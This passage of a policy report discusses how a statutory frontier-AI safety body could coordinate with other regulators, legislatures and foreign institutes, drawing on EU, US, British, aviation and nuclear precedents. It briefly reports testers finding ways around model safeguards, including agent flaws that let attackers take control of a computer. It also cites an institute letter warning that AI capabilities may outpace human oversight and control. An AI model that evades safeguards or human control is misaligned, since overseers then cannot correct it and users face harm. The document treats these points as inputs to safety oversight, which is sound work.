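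| Duty to consult | One authority must ask another before it decides | Brings in outside knowledge | Easy to treat as a formality |
| Joint board | Senior officials settle shared questions together | Can resolve disputes | Slow, and blurs responsibility |
| Memorandum of understanding | Agencies write down who does what | Quick to agree and change | Courts generally can't enforce it |
| Information gateway | The law lets one body give another confidential information | Removes a legal reason to refuse | Permission does not guarantee sharing |

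Duties to consult vary in strength, and Freeman and Rossi arrange the American ones by how much they burden the deciding agency. At the weak end, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" others before it registers a pesticide. When it writes pesticide rules, it must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their views and, if they reply within 30 days, publish their comments with its own response. The federal energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licences unless they conflict with its legal duties, and must publish its reasons if it refuses. At the strong end, the Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste until the EPA agrees.

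For most frontier-AI rules, it is enough to make the safety body publish a reply to other regulators' objections, without giving each of them a veto. In an emergency, the body should be able to halt a model first and consult within days. Ordinary consultation has to start early. Freeman and Rossi note that the offshore regulator broken up after Deepwater Horizon had apparently already approved drilling in the Gulf of Mexico when the government's ocean scientists raised environmental concerns. They also recommend paying for the consulted agency's time, since an office without spare staff can't send useful comments.

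Memoranda of understanding suit practical arrangements between agencies that already want to cooperate. In 1954 the US medicines and trade regulators agreed that normally only one of them would act against a company over prescription-drug advertising. A 2005 agreement set out how the energy regulator could get confidential trading data from the futures regulator, and who it could share the data with. But agencies often don't publish these agreements, and outdated ones can stay in place for years. An AI act could require the safety body to publish its agreements, apart from operational secrets, and to renew them every three years.

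When two agencies regulate the same companies, writing rules together can improve the rules. When the EPA and the US road-safety regulator wrote rules for cars together, they formed joint technical teams, and the road-safety regulator corrected parts of its cost model after seeing the EPA's research, though each agency kept its own model. A safety body and a medicines regulator could likewise build one set of tests for AI medical assistants, so that developers do not face two incompatible sets.

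Overlap also lets companies play regulators off against each other. Freeman and Rossi cite reports that, during the 2008 financial crisis, banks appealed to sympathetic regulators to counter a stricter one. An AI developer could do the same by taking its complaint about the safety body to the industry ministry. Under British competition law, the competition authority shares its powers with sector regulators such as Ofcom. They agree who takes each case, and if they can't, the competition authority decides. An AI act needs a similar rule for settling disagreements, with a deadline of days, because a dispute over who leads can otherwise outlast the incident.

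Agencies can make some arrangements without a statute. They start most joint policymaking voluntarily, according to *When we walk in the White House*. But information gateways need a statute, because an official who shares a company's secrets without legal authority may be committing a crime.

### The EU division of competence

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. The AI Office already supervised the models, and national authorities supervised most systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus of AI Act amendments, gave the Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as its developer, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The change took effect on 2 August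 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Under the exceptions, national authorities still supervise AI systems linked to products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. They also supervise systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

| Case | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
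|---|---|
| A developer's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| An assistant inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Recruitment software that an unrelated company builds on the developer's model | National authority for the software, AI Office for the model |
| A medical device that the developer builds on its own model | National authority for the device, AI Office for the model |
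| A bank's credit-scoring system, built on a model it has bought in | National financial supervisor for the system, AI Office for the model |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Data-protection authorities keep their separate powers over personal data in all these cases.

An earlier version of the text, on the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* page, gave a platform's home country a role where the Commission had not opened proceedings, but the adopted article on competence does not include this fallback. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to announce whether it will act or explain why not. If it refuses, nobody else can enforce the AI Act against that system. A drafter elsewhere could keep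 one lead authority but let a local regulator impose temporary measures if the lead does not answer within, say, ten days.

The rule on incidents also has a gap. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision now report serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. The provision does not mention the country where the harm occurred. If an American company's representative is in Ireland and its system injures someone in Portugal, the Office must inform the Irish authority under this provision but not the Portuguese one.

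Other duties to inform are better placed. The Office must warn the national authority concerned before it restricts or withdraws a system, and it must tell the authority in the provider's home country before an inspection. In return, national authorities must help it with investigations. The original AI Act also has a useful procedure for national authorities that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because they lack information about the underlying model. They can ask the AI Office to obtain the information, and the Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

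Information moves less freely between EU laws. According to a recital in the omnibus, authorities need the company's consent to use what they learn under the platform law to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. Recitals guide courts but do not bind like articles. Even so, an official who used a platform's documents in an AI case without consent would be taking a risk. The restriction protects companies that hand over evidence for one purpose from being fined for another. It goes too far for severe risks, because a company can keep a warning from the people who need it by refusing consent.

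Two advisory bodies connect the AI Office to governments and scientists. Each member state has a representative on the AI Board, which coordinates national practice and advises the Commission. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it decides whether a code of practice is adequate, but the Board can't overrule the Commission. The independent experts on the scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. National authorities may also consult the experts, for a fee that the omnibus ties to the Commission's own rate.

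Central supervision suits frontier models, because 27 countries could not each hire a competent testing team. Nobody yet knows how well the division of work between authorities functions for AI systems. Most duties on high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, so the authorities have had few cases to divide.

### Designs and operators in aviation

European aviation seems to divide its work similarly. EASA, the EU's aviation agency, certifies the design of an aircraft type once for the whole EU. National authorities then license airlines and check their crews and maintenance, although a country can transfer some of this work to EASA. Airlines report faults they find in service, and EASA can order a repair to every aircraft of that type. EASA also inspects the national authorities, which makes it harder for a lax one to go unnoticed.

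Separating oversight of a design from oversight of its use suits AI models well. One team can test a model, and sector regulators can watch how hospitals and banks use it. Reporting problems from users back to the designer suits AI models even better. Suppose a health regulator finds that an assistant recommends the wrong dose. If the hospital gave the assistant bad instructions, the regulator can deal with the hospital. If the model is at fault, the safety body can order a correction that reaches every product built on it.

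The certificate is harder to copy, because frequent changes to a model would soon make it out of date. EASA can also test a wing against a precise standard, but no such standard exists for whether a model will deceive its operator. An airline operates the aircraft it buys, whereas a hospital usually sends questions to a model that runs on the developer's servers. The developer is then both manufacturer and operator, and the local inspector can visit only the customer. A certificate issued at release would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

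A safety body should therefore adopt aviation's reporting loop and its single central examiner, but keep examining the developer after release. The omnibus leaves aviation's enforcement system in place for AI inside aircraft. The Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

### Working with security agencies

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent requires knowledge that governments keep secret. The safety body needs specialists from the defence and intelligence agencies to write the questions and judge the answers. In exchange, it has to accept limits on what it publishes and which of its staff may read the results.

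In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and advises companies and public services on defending their networks. The NCSC can turn the AI Security Institute's test results into advice for defenders. In 2025 they jointly published guidance on how developers can invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards. The government said in October 2026 that it was working with both on its new AI protections, and the institute had again received access to major American models before release, according to ITPro. By then, two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, so the state increasingly depends on the models it tests.

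British law makes it easier to give information to GCHQ than to get information from it. Under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may disclose information to an intelligence service for its work without breaching a duty of confidence. GCHQ may pass on information when this serves its own functions, so it decides whether to share. A statute for the institute could require security agencies to share the information the institute needs to design its tests, and to explain any refusal in writing to a minister and a cleared parliamentary committee. The statute should also name a lead body for emergencies. The NCSC is the natural choice while an attack is under way, and the institute should handle questions about the model.

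CAISI, the American testing centre, inherited agreements from 2024 under which OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models before and after release. In 2025 its testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of the computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Voluntary testing worked well in this case, but OpenAI could have declined the test.

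CAISI has to share this work with larger agencies. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, covers the June 2026 discussion draft and lists the Justice, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies among the centre's partners, "as appropriate". That phrase does not settle whose view prevails when the agencies disagree. Other bills would put a different agency in charge, either the National Security Agency (the American AI Security Act) or Homeland Security (the AI Kill Switch Act). Homeland Security would have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress passed several of these bills unchanged, a developer could face separate reviews by agencies with no duty to compare findings.

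### The White House Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has meanwhile built a process that needs no act of Congress. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord with leading AI companies, which promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the control teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with companies rather than regulating them. Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

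Jay Clayton chairs the Force and remains Director of National Intelligence, so the same person oversees the country's spy agencies and leads its AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office as vice chairs. None of the four works for the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

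The Force has taken on several functions:

- It coordinates the departments that deal with AI risks, including Defense, Justice and Homeland Security.
- It follows up the accord. Clayton said after the first meeting, in mid-October, that the Force had set out a "protocol and path" for implementing it, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).
- It has asked the president's science advisers to study cyber risks, biosecurity and control over models.
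- It is reviewing how companies report breaches and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported.
- It is considering whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

The Force must report to Trump within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. In early December, companies told the White House they would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They want their oversight committee to meet by 31 January. The Justice Department has created its own task force, which will work with Clayton against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who try to compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

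The Force can make powerful departments cooperate, which a small statutory body can't easily do. Freeman and Rossi argue that agencies in serious conflict need an outside push to coordinate, and that a president is well placed to give it. The Force also has the advantage of speed. Clayton held his first meeting within two weeks.

A president can also end such a process in a day, and companies can leave the accord without breaking a law. Trahan complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, and she is right about the law. The Force can recommend a reporting duty but can't impose one on developers.

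A statutory body would still have plenty to do. It could demand access from a company that had left the accord, penalise a missed report and keep test records from one administration to the next. It could also check the auditors, whom the companies choose themselves. But developers might report through the parallel process instead, telling Clayton's staff about an incident and treating their legal duty as done. The act should provide that only a report to the safety body fulfils that duty, and that any official who learns of an incident must pass the information to the body within a day. The safety body should also have a seat on any group that coordinates AI policy.

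Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that when Congress writes coordination into statute, it can blur who answers to the president and insulate agencies from presidential control. That argument has more legal weight after *Slaughter*. A right to information and a written answer should raise fewer objections than a right to block another agency, because the president can still make the decision.

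### State enforcement and federal rules

In a federal system, states can enforce a national rule as well as write their own. Under the June 2026 draft, state attorneys general could have sued developers alongside the federal Attorney General and opted to receive all non-public information from developers' reports and audits. Trahan's office argued that the federal government would then not be "a single point of failure". State enforcement matters if a federal administration loses interest. But if every state opted in, 50 offices would hold details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. States could instead receive incident reports and audit conclusions, while results on weapons stayed with cleared federal staff.

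The sponsors have been divided over whether federal rules should be a minimum or a ceiling. The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of models for three years, after which Congress would have had to decide again. States would have kept their laws on the use of AI products. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, accepts that federal rules may displace state ones but told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a federal ceiling. He is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would set a federal minimum.

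Federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed for some duties and a uniform standard for others. A minimum works well for reporting, audits and whistleblower protection, because a developer can easily send California a longer incident report than Texas requires. But a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, so technical requirements for training and orders to halt a model should be uniform, provided the federal body has the staff and powers to act. If Congress displaces state law before that body exists, nobody will enforce the state or federal rules.

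### Sharing test results abroad

A flaw that testers find in a model in one country is usually present in the same model elsewhere. The British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release in 2024, and then one from OpenAI. The EU AI Office represents the Commission in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the OECD. Institutes can compare methods in such a network without exchanging secrets, but they need firmer legal arrangements to exchange full test results, which may include the exact prompts that make a model explain how to culture a virus.

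Medicines regulators have solved much of this problem. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration and its European counterparts signed a confidentiality commitment that lets the American agency share complete factory inspection reports, including trade secrets. The AI Act already allows something similar. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if a confidentiality arrangement gives adequate protection. Other countries' AI acts should settle at least the following points:

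- who decides which foreign bodies qualify;
- what the safety body may send, such as results and methods but never a copy of the model;
- a ban on using the information for trade policy or to help a domestic developer;
- a ban on passing it on without the sender's consent, including under freedom-of-information law;
- notice to the developer, without a right to veto the exchange;
- an exception for urgent warnings, which may go out before the developer hears of them.

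Ordinary exchanges of information can wait a week for the company's comments. An exception for urgent cases is justified even though developers will dispute it, since Australia learned of the Medicare breach about three months late.

A safety body that accepts a foreign test should still make its own decision. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, relies heavily on the work of its American counterpart, the FAA, when it approves American aircraft. But after the second 737 MAX crash, EASA grounded the aircraft in Europe a day before the FAA did so in the United States. EASA then carried out its own review and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

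## Keeping the body visible and answerable inside a large law

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of 269 pages. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists 46 sections, one of which would establish CAISI. Others cover teacher training, fraud, forecasts of job losses and the cooling of data centres. A legislator who must vote on all 46 together will rarely base that vote on one of them. A drafter can limit this problem by choosing the route through the legislature carefully and by writing provisions into the act that keep the body visible.

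### How a small body disappears

The draft was generous to CAISI, which would have evaluated models, licensed the private assessors and received developers' incident reports. The developers' duties, however, would have lapsed after three years. CAISI could have charged fees to assessors and large developers, and paid its technical experts more than the normal civil-service scale allows.

Most critics objected to the draft's three-year bar on state rules for model development, and little of the reported criticism concerned the centre. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, called any attempt to tie the states' hands unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year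 preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the text within hours. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists 12 earlier bipartisan bills that the draft absorbed, two of them by Ted Lieu. But Lieu joined the commission's other leaders in saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix.

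CAISI lost more when the sponsors divided the package. Saxena reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it by subject. The part covering CAISI went to the Science Committee, with a fifth of the yearly authorisation proposed in the draft. The licensing of assessors and the incident reports went into the FRONTIER Act, which assigned them to an Under Secretary without an office.

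The sponsors hoped the narrower FRONTIER Act would pass. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the six, called it imperfect but wanted a bill "that can actually pass this Congress", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The same six members had backed the June draft. None of that draft's pieces had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte was talking about recombining them for a vote in December.

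A body's funding can also be hidden within a larger total. 10 Downing Street gives a single figure of £500 million from the October 2026 Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so readers can't tell from it how much goes to testing. Outside comparisons of the British and American budgets also differ. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which is between the ratios given by Mint and Transformer. Separate published accounts would settle much of the disagreement.

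A safety body's findings can also disappear from public view. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested models for two years before it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report aggregated its results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) noted, so it shows trends but not which company's safeguards failed.

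Parliament learns about particular models piecemeal. In June 2026 a peer told the Lords that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models before launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway (Hansard). The peer said some of the flaws could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. If the institute had to publish its findings with the developer's reply, members could check whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws before release.

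### Three routes through the legislature

A chapter that sets up a safety body can pass because other chapters of a general AI law are popular. EU legislators added their rules for general-purpose models to a bill that was mainly about how AI is used, and the bill passed. But a dispute over another chapter can delay the safety body, as the one over state law did in Washington. The safety chapter may also get little debate, since a committee that divides ten hours equally among 46 sections spends only 13 minutes on each.

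Amending a bill already in progress avoids the wait for a place in the legislative timetable. Members of the House of Lords tried this with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Their amendments would have let the Secretary of State, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent misuse elsewhere. Mondaq (2026) concluded that the amendments could still proceed but had much poorer prospects. The government's own amendments are more likely to pass. It has a clause on AI security incidents and has promised another that commits it to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

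According to Mondaq, the Lords amendments gave powers to a minister but did not create a body to use them. Legislating by amendment often has this limit. At Westminster, an amendment must be relevant to the bill, so a drafter can add a shutdown power for data centres to a cyber bill but would struggle to add an authority that tests whether models can help with biological weapons.

Late amendments also get less scrutiny, because a clause added in the second House has missed the detailed committee stage in the first. In early 2023 the French government tried to merge IRSN into the nuclear safety regulator, ASN, by amending a bill on faster reactor construction. IRSN was the institute that gave technical advice on nuclear safety. A French government bill needs an impact study and an opinion from the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, but an amendment needs neither. IRSN's staff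 went on strike, and the National Assembly rejected the merger in March. The government introduced a separate bill in December, which became law in May 2024, eleven months after the reactor bill. By then a parliamentary office had studied the question.

In the United States, a provision attached to a larger bill is easy to remove, because the larger bill can pass without it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts this and other failed attempts of this kind. When party leaders agree, though, this route is quick. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for six decades.

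A separate short act makes legislators discuss the body itself. But it needs its own debating time, and in Britain the government controls most of that time. Holmes's bill for an AI Authority has not advanced since he reintroduced it. Another private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by Alex Sobel MP in September 2026, would ban superintelligent systems and faces the same obstacle. Even a popular short bill may have to wait. The bill to put CAISI into law has been waiting since its unanimous committee vote.

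| Route | Odds of passage | Time for scrutiny | Standing of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter in a general AI law | Depend on the most disputed chapter | Long for the law, short for each section | Good links to the law's other duties, but little attention |
| Amendment to a bill in progress | High with government support, low without it | Shortest | Weak; often only new powers for a minister |
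| Separate short act | Fair to high with government time, very low for a private member | Longest for each clause | Strongest; the debate is about the body |

A government that controls the legislative timetable should use a short act. Where floor time is scarce, as in Congress, a chapter in a larger law is more realistic, but it should contain all the clauses on establishment, powers, money and reporting so that the sponsors can move it as a whole when committees divide the bill. An amendment suits a single urgent duty, such as incident reporting, that an existing authority can administer in the meantime.

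### Provisions that keep the body in view

A separate budget line shows legislators when a department has cut the body's funding. France's nuclear regulator complained for years that the state budget split the money for nuclear oversight across several programmes. The merged authority that replaced it has had its own budget programme since 2025. An AI act could require the parent department to publish how much the body requested, received and spent.

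The French authority must also send parliament an annual report on the state of nuclear safety. Its leaders present the report to a parliamentary office with 18 members from each house, who can question them. The report runs to hundreds of pages and names the power plants that did better or worse than the rest, so members can ask specific questions about plants in their constituencies. The authority also publishes the letters its inspectors send to operators, so readers can compare the report with individual cases. An AI body could report on each frontier developer in the same way.

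Such a report needs a committee to receive it. Lau and colleagues write that several incoming committee leaders in Washington are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. If a report goes to eight committees, each may leave it to the others, so the act should name one that must hold a hearing on it.

The right to report directly means that no minister edits the text first. Most US agencies clear their testimony with the White House budget office, but the National Transportation Safety Board does not have to. Its statute requires it to send Congress a copy of any budget request or draft testimony at the same time as it sends the document to the White House, and no other agency may require to review it first. After *Slaughter*, a president might challenge such a clause if it covered a body that enforces the law.

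The board also publishes the replies to its recommendations and its verdict on each reply, and it relies heavily on this public record. Since 1967 it has made more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted over 80% of them. That percentage somewhat overstates the effect of publicity, because the board decides what to ask for and grades the answers, and companies would have made some of the changes anyway. It also doesn't reflect long delays. The board called for automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress made such systems compulsory on many lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. An AI body should therefore publish how long each recommendation has been open, since a safeguard adopted after two years may apply to a model nobody uses any more.

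A named head gives legislators someone to summon. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute for its inquiry into AI and work. The institute did not respond until September, and then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained to the institute's director that this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay may just have been poor scheduling. But the director is a civil servant, and under government guidance civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers. Ministers can also tell Parliament about changes after the fact. Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons science committee about the institute's new name ten days after announcing it in Munich. An act could oblige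 the head to appear within, say, 15 sitting days of a request and to answer in his or her own name.

Outside reviewers can check the work that a safety body keeps confidential. The IAEA has organised several reviews of France's nuclear authority by teams of foreign regulators. A similar team could review an AI body every three years, read a sample of its unpublished findings and report whether the body had good reasons to withhold them. The government should have to reply to the report in writing.

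### The British institute's letter

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister a four-page letter. They wrote that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models and that improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Signs of models improving themselves might appear only after the process had started, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico.

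Burnham quoted the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office announced that he had asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. The government's website listed the Prime Minister's Office as the publisher of the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute also posted the letter, on a site whose footer still placed the institute in the department that Burnham had broken up in July (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

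The letter reached the international press within hours, as few technical reports do. Burnham decided whether and when the public would read it, and he chose the day he called for a G20 agreement on AI. Nothing suggests that he wanted to keep this warning quiet, and the institute often publishes research. But another prime minister could have kept the same letter private. The institute would have had no statutory right to publish it, and Parliament might not have known that it existed.

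A British case shows the harm such control can do. In October 2019 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson, who had to clear it before publication. He did not do so before the December election. The committee then had to be re-formed, and voters could not read the report until July 2020.

An AI act can let the body's advice to ministers stay private, since officials may write more frankly that way, but it should also require the body to publish its own assessment of frontier-AI risks at least once a year. Ministers could see the text five working days before publication and object to particular passages on security grounds. The published version should mark each place where the body removed a passage at their request.

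### Secrets, hazards and early announcements

Developers can fairly object that testers may see unreleased models, safeguards and business plans, and that a company that reads about them in a public report may refuse access next time. In Britain, where access is voluntary, such refusals could end the testing. The objection is much weaker once the law guarantees access, and a report can usually state that a safeguard failed without describing how the company built it. The developer could have 14 days to propose deletions with reasons, but the body should decide, and the legislature's committee should be able to read the full version in confidence.

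Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Software researchers have a workable custom for disclosing flaws. They tell the manufacturer first and typically publish after about 90 days, whether or not the manufacturer has repaired the flaw. This does not work for models that anyone can download, because a repair does not reach copies already in circulation, so the body may have to withhold the details of such a flaw indefinitely.

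| Finding | What the public gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw that the developer has fixed | Model, severity and repair | Soon after the repair |
| Flaw that remains open | Model, severity and the developer's reply | After 90 days |
| Help with weapons | Severity and whether a fix exists; no method | After 90 days, or later if even this would help an attacker |
| Incident under investigation | Established facts, no cause | Within 30 days |

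The exception for hazardous findings should cover only details that would materially help someone cause severe harm. It should never be used to spare a minister or a company embarrassment. The body should review each use every year.

Publicity can also rush the science. Burnham's office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, a deadline based on the diplomatic calendar. Test results are especially easy to announce too soon, because a model may pass in the first week and fail in the third, when testers have found better prompts. The National Transportation Safety Board handles similar pressure by publishing a preliminary report about a month after a major accident. That report gives the known facts but no cause, and the board usually takes one to two years to reach its conclusions. An AI body can't take that long,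 but it could wait until a second team has reproduced a result. The head of the body should choose the publication date, and the act should forbid ministers to announce a finding before that date unless people need an urgent warning.

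## Moving from an interim unit to a statutory body

Britain could open its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 because ministers needed only money and a department to employ the staff. A statute takes far longer. Senate Democrats in Washington formed a working group on AI in 2023, and three years later one of them, John Hickenlooper, complained that Congress had made too little progress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena reported that Obernolte, still waiting that month for a floor vote on any part of his draft, called the process "frustratingly slow".

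An interim unit also helps legislators learn what the law should contain, because testers who have examined dozens of models know which kinds of access they lacked. Sometimes a bill copies what officials already do. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models, although the June 2026 executive order rules out compulsory licensing.

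Without a statute, however, the practice can stay private. Before the November 2026 elections, the White House had described its framework for reviewing models to a handful of companies but had not published the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Campaign groups asked for the rules, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to get them. A regulator writing binding rules under a US statute would normally have to publish a proposal first.

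### What has to move

By the time the statute is passed, the interim unit already has staff, suppliers and confidential information belonging to others. British acts usually move these to the new body through a transfer scheme, a legal document listing the staff, property, contracts and debts that pass on a fixed day. The contracts then continue as if the new body had signed them.

| What moves | What can go wrong | Clause that helps |
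|---|---|---|
| Staff contracts | Testers lose pension rights or their specialist allowance and leave | Earlier service counts as continuous, and pay stays the same for at least a year |
| Model-access agreements | A developer withdraws because the new body can fine it | A legal right of access begins on opening day |
| Confidential data | Companies supplied it for research and object to its use in enforcement | An information gateway to the new body, with limits on use in penalty cases |
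| Computing contracts | The supplier refuses the new customer or raises the price | The scheme covers the contract, and the ministry guarantees payment for a year |
| Guidance already issued | Nobody knows whether it still applies | It stays in force for 12 months unless the body replaces it |

Access agreements are the hardest to transfer. If a developer signed only a statement of intent, no court would enforce it, so the scheme has no enforceable commitment to pass on. Computing contracts can also be difficult, because an act of the British Parliament may not bind a cloud company whose contract is governed by Californian law. The new body may need the company's signature to take over the contract.

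The statutory body should not fine a developer based on results from voluntary tests done before the act existed, or other companies will stop cooperating as soon as a bill appears. But it should be free to use those results to order a repair or halt a dangerous model.

Much of this work is unnecessary if the legislature gives the new powers to the organisation that already hosts the unit. Britain has done this in some cases and given the powers to a different organisation in others.

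### The nuclear regulator, 2011 to 2014

In February 2011 British ministers announced that they would legislate for an independent nuclear regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation opened on 1 April 2011 as an interim agency of the Health and Safety Executive. The Energy Bill reached Parliament in November 2012 and became law on 18 December 2013. The Office became a statutory body with its own legal personality on 1 April 2014.

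The interim Office's inspectors used the Executive's powers, so it did not have to wait for its own. Its chief inspector reviewed the lessons of Fukushima for the government in 2011. In late 2012 the Office licensed the Hinkley Point C site, the first licence for a new British nuclear power station in 25 years. It also took in the transport department's specialists on moving radioactive material. The organisation was already running when the bill passed, and it needed only three and a half months to become a separate body.

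The three-year interim arrangement did less harm than it might have, and it would be hard to show that it made reactors less safe. But the Office had its own board while the Executive's board remained legally responsible, so two boards oversaw one regulator. Staff also had to work under an arrangement that everyone knew was temporary.

### The Digital Markets Unit, 2021 to 2025

The Digital Markets Unit waited longer for its powers. The government set it up inside the Competition and Markets Authority on 7 April 2021 to oversee the largest technology companies, but the rules it was meant to apply did not yet exist. Ministers promised only a draft bill in May 2022 and introduced the full bill in April 2023. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act became law on 24 May 2024, and the powers took effect on 1 January 2025, three years and nine months after the unit opened.

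The Act gives those powers to the authority itself, so no staff or contracts had to move to a new body. Before the powers began, the authority recruited staff, studied the markets and prepared guidance, publishing the final version in December 2024. It opened its first case, on Google's search engine, two weeks after the powers began, and designated Google as subject to the new rules in October 2025.

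The delay disrupted the authority's work on mobile phones. In June 2021 the authority began studying the hold that Apple and Google have over phone software. In December 2021 it provisionally decided against a full market investigation under its existing powers, largely because it expected the new regime to deal with the problems. When the legislation was delayed, the authority changed its mind, and in November 2022 it opened an investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming. Apple argued that the authority had missed its legal deadlines. A tribunal agreed in March 2023 and stopped the investigation, which the authority could resume only after the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in November.

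Expecting the statute had discouraged the authority from using powers it already had. The same could happen with AI if a data-protection or cybersecurity regulator leaves a difficult case for a safety body that has only been proposed in a bill. Ministers who announce a new body should tell existing regulators to keep using their powers until a named date.

Frontier AI is closer to the second case than the first, because few countries have an existing regulator whose powers an AI unit could borrow. Britain's AI institute has been interim for just over three years, slightly longer than the nuclear regulator was, and the government has not introduced a bill to give it powers.

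### Two renamings

Until a unit has a statutory basis, ministers can change its purpose. Britain did this in February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. Jackson reported that Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and closer links with the defence ministry's laboratory. Its listed priorities became chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

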